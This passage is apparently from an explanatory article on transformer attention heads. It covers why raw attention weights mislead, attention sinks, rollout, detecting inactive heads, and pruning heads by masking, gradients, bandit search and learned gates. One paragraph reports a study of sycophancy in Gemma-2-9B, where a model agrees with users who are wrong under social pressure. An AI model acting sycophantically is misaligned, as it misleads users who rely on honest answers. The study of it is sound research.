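*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several corrections to raw attention weights, including a proposal by Brunner and colleagues (2020) to subtract the part that has no effect on the output. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) call the formal arguments against attention as an explanation incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", which keeps only the effective components of the weights. In experiments on four datasets, they report that it provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for a model's output in tasks that depend on context. That would be a good defence of corrected weights, but not of the raw weights that most attention visualisations display.

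### A large weight on a short vector

The arithmetic so far concerns the sum. A simpler problem is that each weight multiplies a vector, and the vectors differ in length. What a head writes at position $i$ because of token $j$ is $a_{ij}v_jW_O$, and the length of that contribution is

$$\lVert a_{ij}v_jW_O\rVert=a_{ij}\,\lVert v_jW_O\rVert$$

Ranking tokens by attention weight alone can put them in the wrong order. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, about 22 times as much.

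Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore analysed the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. They found that BERT's separator tokens, which get much of the attention, have short vectors and so contribute much less than their weights suggest. This fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to a separator when the head's usual function doesn't apply.

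Even the length of a token's contribution doesn't reliably measure its influence on the answer. If a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and their vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), both contributions have length 1 but they sum to zero. A long vector can also point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

### Attention sinks

In generative models, which usually have no separators, the attention sink that draws most of a head's weight is often the first token, whatever that token is. The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still put its weight somewhere. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head can give it almost all of the weight and still output almost nothing.

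The position of the sink varies between models. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attention patterns in several open models. Llama-3.1-8B has its sink at the first token, while Qwen2.5-7B tends to have it at the second. OLMo-2-7B splits the weight between the first token and a later one.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, traced sinks at least partly to the rule that weights sum to 1. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, and no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax but scaled each head's output by factors between 0 and 1 that the model computes for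 each token. This let a head reduce its output directly, and attention on the first token fell sharply.

Leaving the sink out of a picture of attention weights can make the picture more misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.98 to the sink, 0.015 to "cat" and 0.005 to everything else combined. If a researcher drops the sink and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the weight on "cat" rises to 0.75, and a head that may be doing almost nothing appears to concentrate on one word.

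### Positions that already mix many tokens

In the first layer of a transformer, the vector at "boring" holds little besides that word and its position. By the tenth layer, earlier heads have added information from other words, so a large weight on "boring" may matter because of information that came from "never". Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing in recurrent encoders, and in a transformer it happens in layer after layer.

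Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. It averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one table, $A_\ell$. It then assumes that half of each position's vector comes from attention and the other half from the residual stream. Multiplying the tables of successive layers gives the share of each position that comes from each input token:

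$$R_\ell=\left(\tfrac12A_\ell+\tfrac12I\right)R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own content. For example, suppose a two-layer model processes the text "never boring overall". In layer 1, "boring" gives an attention weight of 0.8 to "never" and 0.2 to itself, while "overall" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "overall" gives 0.9 to "boring" and 0.1 to itself.

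| Reading from "overall" after layer 2 | never | boring | overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in layer 2 alone | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rollout, half from the residual stream | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Rollout, nothing from the residual stream | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The layer 2 weights don't show that "never" plays a part. Rollout recovers the connection by multiplying 0.45, which is half of 0.9, by 0.4, the share of "boring" that came from "never", to get 0.18. But the result depends heavily on the assumed half. The last row shows that "never" counts less than "boring" with that assumption but four times as much without it. In a real model, the balance between attention and the residual stream varies by layer and token.

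Rollout also has the problems of the weights it multiplies. It ignores the length of the vectors and counts attention on a sink as if that attention delivered content. Averaging the heads dilutes any single head that does something distinctive. Because all the shares are positive, rollout can't show that "never" reverses the effect of "boring". Rollout is a better guide than the weights of one late layer to where information could have come from, but it doesn't measure influence.

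### Heads that can be zeroed on a given input

If a head gives nearly all its attention to a sink with a tiny value vector, switching off the head should do no harm. Guo and colleagues (2024) called such heads dormant and tested three of them in Llama 2 7B, one at a time. They found the effect of removing a head could differ between Wikipedia text and GitHub code. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues extended this work to all the heads of 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

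They compared six ways to spot an inactive head:

| Score | Sign that a head may be inactive |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy, or spread, of the weights | Low: attention falls on very few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Small |
| Average length of all value vectors | Small |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Small |
| Average length of the head's output | Small |

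Each score also had a second version, divided by the average for all heads in the same layer, for a total of 12. Dividing helps because typical lengths vary widely between layers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a head's output before the output projection. They got similar results when they repeated the test on three models and measured the outputs after the projection.

The main test used MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. For every question, the researchers computed a score for each head, zeroed the heads whose scores fell beyond a threshold, and let the model answer. Unlike in pruning, the set of zeroed heads changed from one question to the next. The researchers varied the threshold to find the largest average share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

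| Model | Zeroed by first-token weight (% of heads) | Zeroed by the best other score (% of heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

With the best other score for each model, an average of more than 12% of heads could be removed. First-token weight missed more than half of the inactive heads, or over 7% of all heads. The comparison is somewhat unfair to first-token weight, because the right-hand column uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after the results were known. But the same score, average output length relative to the layer, was best in eight of the 14 models, so this choice explains only part of the gap. First-token weight was best in three models.

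In the OLMo-2 models, where this score failed, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to an average first-token weight of 0.077 to mark 15% of heads as inactive on MMLU. A weight that low hardly indicates an attention sink. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the threshold was 0.265, and the marked heads were in different layers. With relative output length, the thresholds were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, and the marked heads had a similar spread across layers on both tests. Across all models, the best other scores found even more removable heads on PIQA, 21.38% on average, and 14.45% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

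These percentages are for answers that a model gives in a single pass. When a model writes a longer text, wrongly zeroing one head can introduce errors into everything that follows, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test that. The best score also doesn't save any computation, because a head has to produce its output before anyone can measure the output's length. A head that is inactive on one question may be needed for the next.

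### A large shift in attention with little effect

A head's attention can also change a lot between two situations without affecting the answer much. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, 948 situations that put it under social pressure to agree. In each one, the model played a neutral person and three sycophantic ones, who agreed out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict.

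Of all the heads Jain and colleagues examined, head 12 in layer 26 shifted its attention the most between the neutral and the sycophantic roles. Its attention over the prompt changed in all three sycophantic roles, but removing the head barely changed the model's outputs. They conclude that the shift resulted from information already in the residual stream and did not cause the sycophantic answers. That is plausible, but removing one head can't rule out that other heads supplied the same information, and the study found heads elsewhere in the model that compensate for one another.

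Head 7 in layer 30 was the opposite case. Jain and colleagues tracked six measures for every head, covering where it attended, how widely it spread its attention and how large its output vector was. This head did not stand out on any of them, but judged by ablation, it carried the information most specific to sycophancy of any head in the study.

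## How much does a model lose when its heads are masked?

Masking a head while a model works on a task tests the head's importance more directly than measuring its attention does. Michel and colleagues masked heads in two trained models. One was an English-to-French translation model with 96 heads of each of its three types. They scored its output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. The other was the base version of BERT, further trained on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Masking any one head made little difference in most cases, but both models performed much worse when most of their heads were masked at once.

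### Masking one head

With all its heads active, the translation model scored 36.05 BLEU. Michel and colleagues masked each of its 96 encoder heads in turn and translated the same test set. Masking made a statistically significant difference at the 1% level for only eight heads, and for four of those it raised the score, by 0.15 to 0.24 BLEU. The largest fall was 0.53. About one of the 96 tests would pass the 1% level by chance even if no head mattered, so most of the eight effects are probably real, but they are small.

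Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That condition matters because if two heads supply the same information, masking either one does little harm, but masking both may do a lot. The other heads also stayed fixed in these experiments. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that a head's importance can look different if the others can adapt to its removal through training.

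If masking a head raises the model's score, the head was doing slight harm on that test set. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searches language models for small sets of heads that can be masked together to improve performance on a task. It chooses the set before measuring the improvement on new data, because the best of many candidate sets will look good partly by luck.

Michel and colleagues repeated the test on a different kind of text to check whether the same heads mattered. In both models, the effects of masking each head on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. They took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important. That claim seems too strong given only two datasets per task, and a correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one dataset account for only a quarter of the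 variation in the other.

Some individual heads in current generative models may matter far more. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that masking one head cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper reasonably draws no conclusion from these results. In the 7-billion-parameter model, one of three randomly chosen heads from early layers also cut accuracy by 45.4 points when masked. The models may also have stopped producing answers in the expected format, rather than lost the ability to reason.

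### Keeping one head per layer

Michel and colleagues then masked all but one head of a given type in one layer, leaving the other layers intact. The table shows the change in BLEU when they kept the best head.

| Type of head | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Encoder-decoder | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
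| Decoder | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

Most layers needed only one head, although the model was trained with 16 in each. The main exception was the last encoder-decoder layer, where keeping only one head lowered the model's score by more than a third. This is the last layer in which the decoder attends to the source sentence, which may be why it needs several heads. In BERT, reducing any one layer to a single head lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant.

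These results somewhat understate the loss, because Michel and colleagues picked the best head using the same test set they measured the loss on. When they picked it on other data, the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 BLEU, and masking the other heads changed the score significantly in half of the translation model's 18 attention layers. It still made no significant difference in any of BERT's layers.

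### Estimating importance from gradients

A model with 288 heads has $2^{288}$ possible masks, so researchers can't test them all to find out how many heads it can lose in total. Michel and colleagues instead ranked the heads and removed them in order. Ranking heads by ablating each one alone takes a separate run over the test data for every head, so they used an estimate that needs less computation.

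Let $\mathcal L(\xi_h)$ be the loss on one input, the error that training tries to reduce, as a function of one head's mask. All other masks stay at 1. Masking the head moves $\xi_h$ from 1 to 0. A first-order estimate follows the slope of the loss at 1 for that whole distance:

$$\mathcal L(0)\approx\mathcal L(1)+(0-1)\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathcal L(0)-\mathcal L(1)\approx-\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1}$$

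The mask affects the loss only by scaling the head's output. The chain rule therefore turns the slope into a dot product between that output and the gradient of the loss with respect to it:

$$\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1}=\mathrm{head}_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\,\mathrm{head}_h(x)}$$

For a text with several positions, the dot products at all positions add up. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the result for every head at once. The importance score $I_h$ is the average absolute value over many inputs:

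$$I_h=\mathbb E_x\left|\mathrm{head}_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{head}_h(x)}\right|$$

Suppose a head writes (2, −1) on one input, where the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), and has the opposite effect on another input:

| Input | Head output | Gradient | Dot product | Estimated change in loss if masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
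| B | (1, 2) | (−0.3, −0.1) | −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 | +0.5 |

The head does harm on input A and helps on input B. The two dot products average to zero, which would make the head look irrelevant, but their absolute values average to 0.5. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the same score with the same justification. However, the score measures how sensitive the model is to a head, not whether the head is useful, so a head that did harm on every input would rank as high as one that helped equally on every input.

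*Entropy Meets Importance* also notes that two heads with very different attention patterns can score alike if their outputs are comparable.

### Where the estimate fails

The slope of the loss at a mask value of 1 can give a poor estimate of the loss at 0. In the toy model that continues "the cat sat", head B writes (2, −1) and "down" has a probability of 88%. If "down" is the correct word, the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.13. Masking head B lowers the probability to 27% and raises the loss to 1.31, an increase of 1.19. The gradient of the loss with respect to the two logits before masking is (−0.12, 0.12), so the estimated increase is only 0.36.

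The estimate is too low because the softmax has begun to saturate. When a model is confident, small changes in the logits hardly affect the loss, even if a large change would reverse the answer. Suppose the logit difference is 10 and one head contributes 12 of it. Masking that head raises the loss by 2.13, but the estimated increase is only about 0.0005. *Entropy Meets Importance* bounds the increase in loss by a first-order term plus a quadratic one, and argues that the first-order term usually dominates. That may be true of a typical head, but the estimate can still miss a head with an unusually large effect.

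Interactions between heads cause errors too. For example, suppose two heads each add 6 to a logit difference that would be −3 without them, bringing it to 9. Masking either one leaves a difference of 3 and a loss of 0.05, but masking both leaves −3 and a loss of 3.05. Suppose also that masking a third head always adds 0.1 to the loss. Someone who used single ablations to choose two heads to remove would pick the pair, and the loss would be 3.05. Removing the third head and one of the pair would have given a loss of only about 0.15. Ranking heads by the gradient score would lead to the same mistake, because that score is also computed for each head with all the others present.

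Michel and colleagues got better results ranking heads by the gradient score than by the change in BLEU or accuracy when each head was masked alone. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) also found that ranking by accuracy differences worked much worse than ranking by its own attribution score, which was competitive with the gradient score. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MultiNLI was about 60% using the attribution score and 40% using the gradient score. One likely reason accuracy differences rank heads poorly is that accuracy reflects only answers that change, so most heads get a difference close to zero and their order is largely noise. The loss also reflects small shifts in confidence.

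### Removing heads in bulk

Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without a noticeable effect, and BERT could lose 40%, which is about 58 heads in each case. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads without a noticeable effect.

The number of heads that could be removed also depended on their type. The translation model still scored around 30 BLEU without 80% of either its encoder heads or its decoder self-attention heads, but its performance collapsed when more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads were removed.

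To see when this redundancy develops, Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-English model and repeated the pruning after each epoch, or pass through the training data. After one or two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads they removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth epoch, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original BLEU, which is still a substantial loss but much smaller than early in training. They inferred that the important heads emerge early, though not immediately.

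### Pruning current generative models

More recent work shows how much the apparent damage depends on the test. In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) removed a quarter of the heads from Llama 3.1-8B without retraining it. They compared their own method, HARP, with four older ones, which rank heads by weight size (magnitude), gradients (LLM-Pruner), weights and activations together (Wanda) or how much activations fluctuate (FLAP). The tests included TriviaQA, which requires short factual answers, and the multiple-choice tests MMLU and WinoGrande.

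| Method | TriviaQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 70.59 | 49.66 | 65.30 | 77.58 |
| Magnitude | 57.08 | 2.58 | 58.20 | 77.43 |
| LLM-Pruner | 55.25 | 2.58 | 34.33 | 77.03 |
| Wanda | 45.05 | 0.76 | 39.45 | 76.64 |
| FLAP | 56.44 | 0.83 | 32.01 | 65.51 |
| HARP | 61.45 | 36.16 | 64.83 | 78.06 |

Three of the older pruning methods barely lower a model's score on WinoGrande, but the same pruned models solve almost no GSM8K problems. Liu and Liu attribute much of this difference to answer length. An unpruned model usually finishes a TriviaQA answer within 16 tokens but often needs up to 256 for a GSM8K solution. If pruning gave each token a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, 85% of 16-token answers would avoid such an error, but only 8% of 256-token answers would. Many of the 2019 results that showed little loss from pruning came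 from classification tasks, where BERT makes a single prediction.

HARP removes the queries and keys from every head in the top eight layers, so each position there attends only to itself. Each layer still applies its value and output matrices, but multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1. Liu and Liu choose this factor for each layer by trying 11 settings. The chosen factors were 0.8 in the top layer and 0.2 or less in the other seven. In three layers the factor was 0, which is the same as masking all 32 heads. With every factor fixed at 1, accuracy on GSM8K was only 1.29%. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from the altered layers' output rather than from the loss of their attention patterns.

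The position of the altered layers also mattered. With the factors at 1, the model averaged 60.39% on six multiple-choice benchmarks when the top eight layers were altered and 32.72% when the bottom eight were.

No method of ranking heads is best for every model. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) compared several using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. In LLaMA-3-8B, a gradient score did best, with perplexities of 11.1, 17.7 and 47.9 after 12.5%, 25% and 50% of heads were removed. The paper's own score, which is based only on unusually large weights, gave 20.4, 41.4 and 7,227 at the same levels. In OPT-6.7B, an older model without grouped-query attention, the paper's score did best at 12.5%, with a perplexity of 18.5 against 28.5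 for the gradient score.

With the gradient ranking, Mistral-7B's perplexity was 93.6 after 12.5% of its heads were removed but only 13.3 after 25% were. The larger set includes the smaller one, so removing more heads apparently undid most of the damage. Interactions between heads could cause this, but so could an error, which is harder to rule out because Dewage and colleagues used only one random seed.

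### Measuring damage as the mask grows

One way to account for interactions between heads is to remove one head, then retest the others. This takes many tests, and a test on a small batch of text is noisy. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (Ameen and Vadera, 2026) treats the choice of tests as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machines to keep playing while still learning what each one pays.

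Each trial masks one more head temporarily and compares the loss with and without it on the same batch. If the loss rises by $d$, the head gets the reward

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{d/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.02$$

A head gets a reward of 0.5 if masking it doesn't change the loss, and 0.27 if masking it raises the loss by 0.02. The method favours heads with high average rewards but also returns to heads it has rarely tried. After 32 trials, it permanently masks the head with the highest average and starts again with the others. Ameen and Vadera tried two common rules for choosing the next trial, UCB and Thompson sampling. They also ran a greedy search, which tests candidates directly and takes the best. The table shows the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text with about 10% of heads masked.

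| Model | Random heads (%) | Gradient score (%) | Greedy search (%) | Bandit, UCB (%) | Bandit, Thompson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 158.91 | 13.35 | 4.69 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.70 | 8.38 | 7.59 | 1.70 | 0.92 |
| OPT-125M | 21.43 | 6.05 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| OPT-350M | 11.51 | 12.60 | 0.03 | −1.37 | −1.46 |
| Pythia-160M | 259.03 | 23.27 | 13.46 | 8.62 | 7.76 |
| Pythia-410M | 538.26 | 209.50 | 222.09 | 26.58 | 16.50 |
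| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.08 | 302.34 | 47.75 | 6.76 | 11.20 |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, selecting heads by gradient score gave a much worse set than selecting them at random. Ameen and Vadera computed the score from a head's weights rather than its mask, so their result doesn't test the 2019 score exactly, but it is a serious reason to be cautious about one-off rankings.

The averages make the bandit's advantage over the greedy search look more certain than it is. Ameen and Vadera highlight 28 comparisons between the two methods, but only six remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The bandit searched only among heads with small weights, at most 48 per model, and Ameen and Vadera did not measure how much this restriction helped. The bandit also still adds one head at a time, so it can miss a good combination.

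The small improvement in OPT-350M also did not carry over to other text. Ameen and Vadera chose heads using Wikipedia text and evaluated them on LAMBADA, where perplexity rose by 3.51% with UCB and 4.50% with Thompson sampling.

### What pruning saves

Even when pruning heads does little harm, it often cuts parameters and computation by a smaller share than it cuts heads, because the feed-forward blocks remain. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling* that Transformer-XL, a generative model from 2019, keeps 81% of its parameters and 73% of its computation when it loses half of its heads.

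Grouped-query attention reduces the saving further. As *QK-Wanda* (2026) notes, Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads. Every head's slice of a weight matrix has the same size. An older layer with 32 complete heads has 128 slices, four per head. The grouped layer has 80: 32 for queries, 32 for outputs, eight for keys and eight for values. The saving from removing 16 query heads depends on which ones go:

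| 16 heads removed from one layer | Slices removed | Share of attention weights | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 64 of 128 | 50% | Halved |
| Grouped, two from each group | 32 of 80 | 40% | Unchanged |
| Grouped, four whole groups | 40 of 80 | 50% | Halved |

*Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes each key-value head together with all its query heads, and uses perplexity to choose which ones. This saves more memory than removing query heads alone, but an important query head may be removed because the others in its group are dispensable. There is also less memory left to save, because sharing keys and values already shrinks their storage by a factor of four in Llama 3 and up to 16 in Qwen3-235B, according to *KVzap* (2026).

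Dewage and colleagues found that pruning half the heads removes about 16% of a model's parameters in the older attention design and 8% with grouped queries. The pruned models ran at nearly the same speed as before, from slightly slower to 3.5% faster, because the researchers had only set the weights to zero and standard software still computes with zeros.

Actually removing the computation speeds up processing most for long texts, because the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the text's length. HARP cut Llama 3.1-8B's processing time by about 4% for 1,024 tokens and 16.7% for 65,536 tokens, while removing only 3.3% of its parameters.

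## How can a model be trained to select the heads it needs?

Removing heads one at a time can miss those that do the same job as another head, and there are too many combinations to test them all. A model with $n$ heads has $2^n$ subsets of heads, or about 281 trillion for the 48 encoder heads of a standard translation model. Even if exactly ten of those heads are kept, there are 6.5 billion possible sets, and testing one per second would take about 200 years. Since 2019, researchers have avoided this search by giving each head an adjustable gate and letting training open or close all the gates together.

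### From a switch to a gate

A gate is a head mask that can take any value from 0 to 1. With a gate of 0.3, a head writes its usual vector at 30% of its length. Because a gate's value can change gradually, gradient descent can train it in small steps, just as it trains the model's weights. Each step adjusts the gates using the slope of the loss with respect to each one. Michel and colleagues' gradient score also uses this slope, but training recomputes it after every step, with all the other gates at their current values.

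Training also needs a penalty on open gates, because a head that makes no difference to the loss would otherwise keep its initial gate value. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of open gates, known as the $L_0$ norm, because that number doesn't change when a gate moves from 0.8 to 0.7, so its gradient is zero. The sum of the gate values does have a useful gradient, but penalising it can fail if the model's weights are training at the same time. Training could lower a gate from 1 to 0.1 and make the head's output matrix ten times larger, which would cut that gate's penalty by 90% and leave the head's output unchanged.

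Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this problem for neurons in image classifiers by making each gate random. At every training step, the model draws a new value for the gate. Training adjusts a single number, $\log\alpha$, which makes high or low values more likely:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big((\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, which also lies between 0 and 1.
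3. Stretch $s$ to a slightly wider range, from $\gamma=-0.1$ to $\zeta=1.1$, by computing $1.2s-0.1$.
4. Replace a negative result with 0 and a result above 1 with 1.

The values follow what Louizos and colleagues call the Hard Concrete distribution. Without the stretch, the gate would never be exactly 0, because a sigmoid never is. The probability that the gate is open, meaning above 0, is

$$P(g\neq 0)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

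Louizos and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2/3, so the term $\beta\log(0.1/1.1)$ equals −1.60. For a gate with $\log\alpha=-2$, the probability of being open is sigmoid(−2 + 1.60) = sigmoid(−0.40) = 0.40. If the random number $u$ is 0.5, for example, $s$ is 0.05, the stretched value is −0.04 and the gate is 0. If $u$ is 0.9, $s$ is 0.57 and the gate is 0.59. The same settings give these probabilities:

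| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 (%) | Between 0 and 1 (%) | Exactly 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 91.7 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| −2 | 59.9 | 37.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 37.4 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 91.7 |

The probability of being open changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so gradient descent can use it as a penalty. Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0)$$

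An open gate adds at most $\lambda$ to the total loss, so closing it lowers the total if the task loss rises by less than the amount the gate added.

This method can handle the earlier example of two heads that cover for each other, where masking one raises the loss by 0.05 and masking both raises it by 3.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, closing one gate is worthwhile. Closing the other would then raise the loss by another 3.00, so that gate should stay open. Because the two heads are interchangeable, which one is kept depends on chance.

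### The heads that survive in a translation model

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied these gates to attention heads. Each of their models translated English into Russian, German or French and had 48 heads of each of the three types. They trained these models on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and another English-Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles.

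Before any heads were removed, layer-wise relevance propagation was used to estimate how much each encoder head contributed to the model's choice of words. This method starts with the logit of the model's top choice and divides it among the neurons that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons add 3 and 1 to a sum, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The method repeats this division backwards through the model until it reaches the heads. It ignores nonlinear activation functions, so the results are approximate. In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance scores than the others.

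Voita and colleagues then examined the attention patterns of the highest-ranked heads and found three functions. They called a head positional if its largest weight went to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. This position was always the previous or next token. The attention of these heads was also concentrated, with an average largest weight above 0.8, and most of them were among the most relevant heads.

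To identify syntactic heads, they compared attention with parses produced by software, as Clark and colleagues did for BERT. A head counted as syntactic if it found a relation at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the most common distance between the related words. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each relation in the English-Russian models, followed by the accuracy of the guess.

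| Reading from → to | WMT: best head / guess (%) | Subtitles: best head / guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

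The evidence is strong for objects, as it was in BERT, and weak for adjectives. For subjects, it depends on the training data. Voita and colleagues suspect this has to do with grammatical person, since 53% of subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person ("I", "you"), compared with 9% in the WMT data. Russian verbs change with the person of the subject, so identifying the subject should help more when translating subtitles. Voita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

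The third function was attention to rare words. In every model, one first-layer head was far more relevant than the others in that layer and tended to attend to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the subtitle model, it picked the rarest token 66% of the time and one of the two rarest 83% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words. Its largest attention weight was low on average, so someone looking only for concentrated attention would have missed it.

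### Pruning with gates

The relevance ranking didn't show whether the other heads did something useful that was harder to recognise. To find out, Voita and colleagues added a Hard Concrete gate to every encoder head in the trained models and continued training with the penalty. They trained the encoder's weights along with the gates but froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for lost encoder heads.

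Almost all the gates ended up nearly always open or nearly always closed. The random draws probably helped, because a gate with a middling $\log\alpha$ makes a head's output unpredictable. Voita and colleagues could therefore fix each gate at 0 or 1 after training and use the result as an ordinary, smaller transformer. They repeated the process with different values of $\lambda$ to get models of different sizes.

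On the WMT data, an encoder that kept ten of its 48 heads scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On the subtitles, an encoder with four heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU. At least two of that encoder's six layers had no attention heads left.

The specialised heads were removed last. Voita and colleagues removed almost two thirds of an encoder's heads, and the 17 that remained still performed all the functions the team had identified.

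In another experiment, they put gates on all three types of head and trained the whole model. They also trained new models from scratch with the same small number of heads in each layer:

| Data | Encoder heads | Decoder self-attention heads | Encoder-decoder heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 | 21 | 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
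| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 27 | 31 | 46 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The full models, with 144 heads, scored 29.6 on WMT and 32.4 on the subtitles. Pruning removed encoder heads first and mostly kept encoder-decoder heads longest, especially in the decoder's upper layers. That fits Michel and colleagues' finding that the last encoder-decoder layer most needed several heads.

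The pruned models also scored up to 0.5 BLEU higher than small models trained from scratch. Heads that can be removed after training may therefore still be useful during it. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important functions when a model starts with only a few.

The experiment shows that further training can turn a 48-head encoder into a ten-head encoder that translates almost as well. It doesn't show that the original encoder used only ten heads, because the weights changed while the gates closed. As the number of heads fell, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations, which other heads had tracked before. The relevance ranking, which describes the original model, also tends to place the specialised heads higher. Those heads therefore probably mattered before pruning, but the others may have contributed too.

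### Fixing the number of heads in advance

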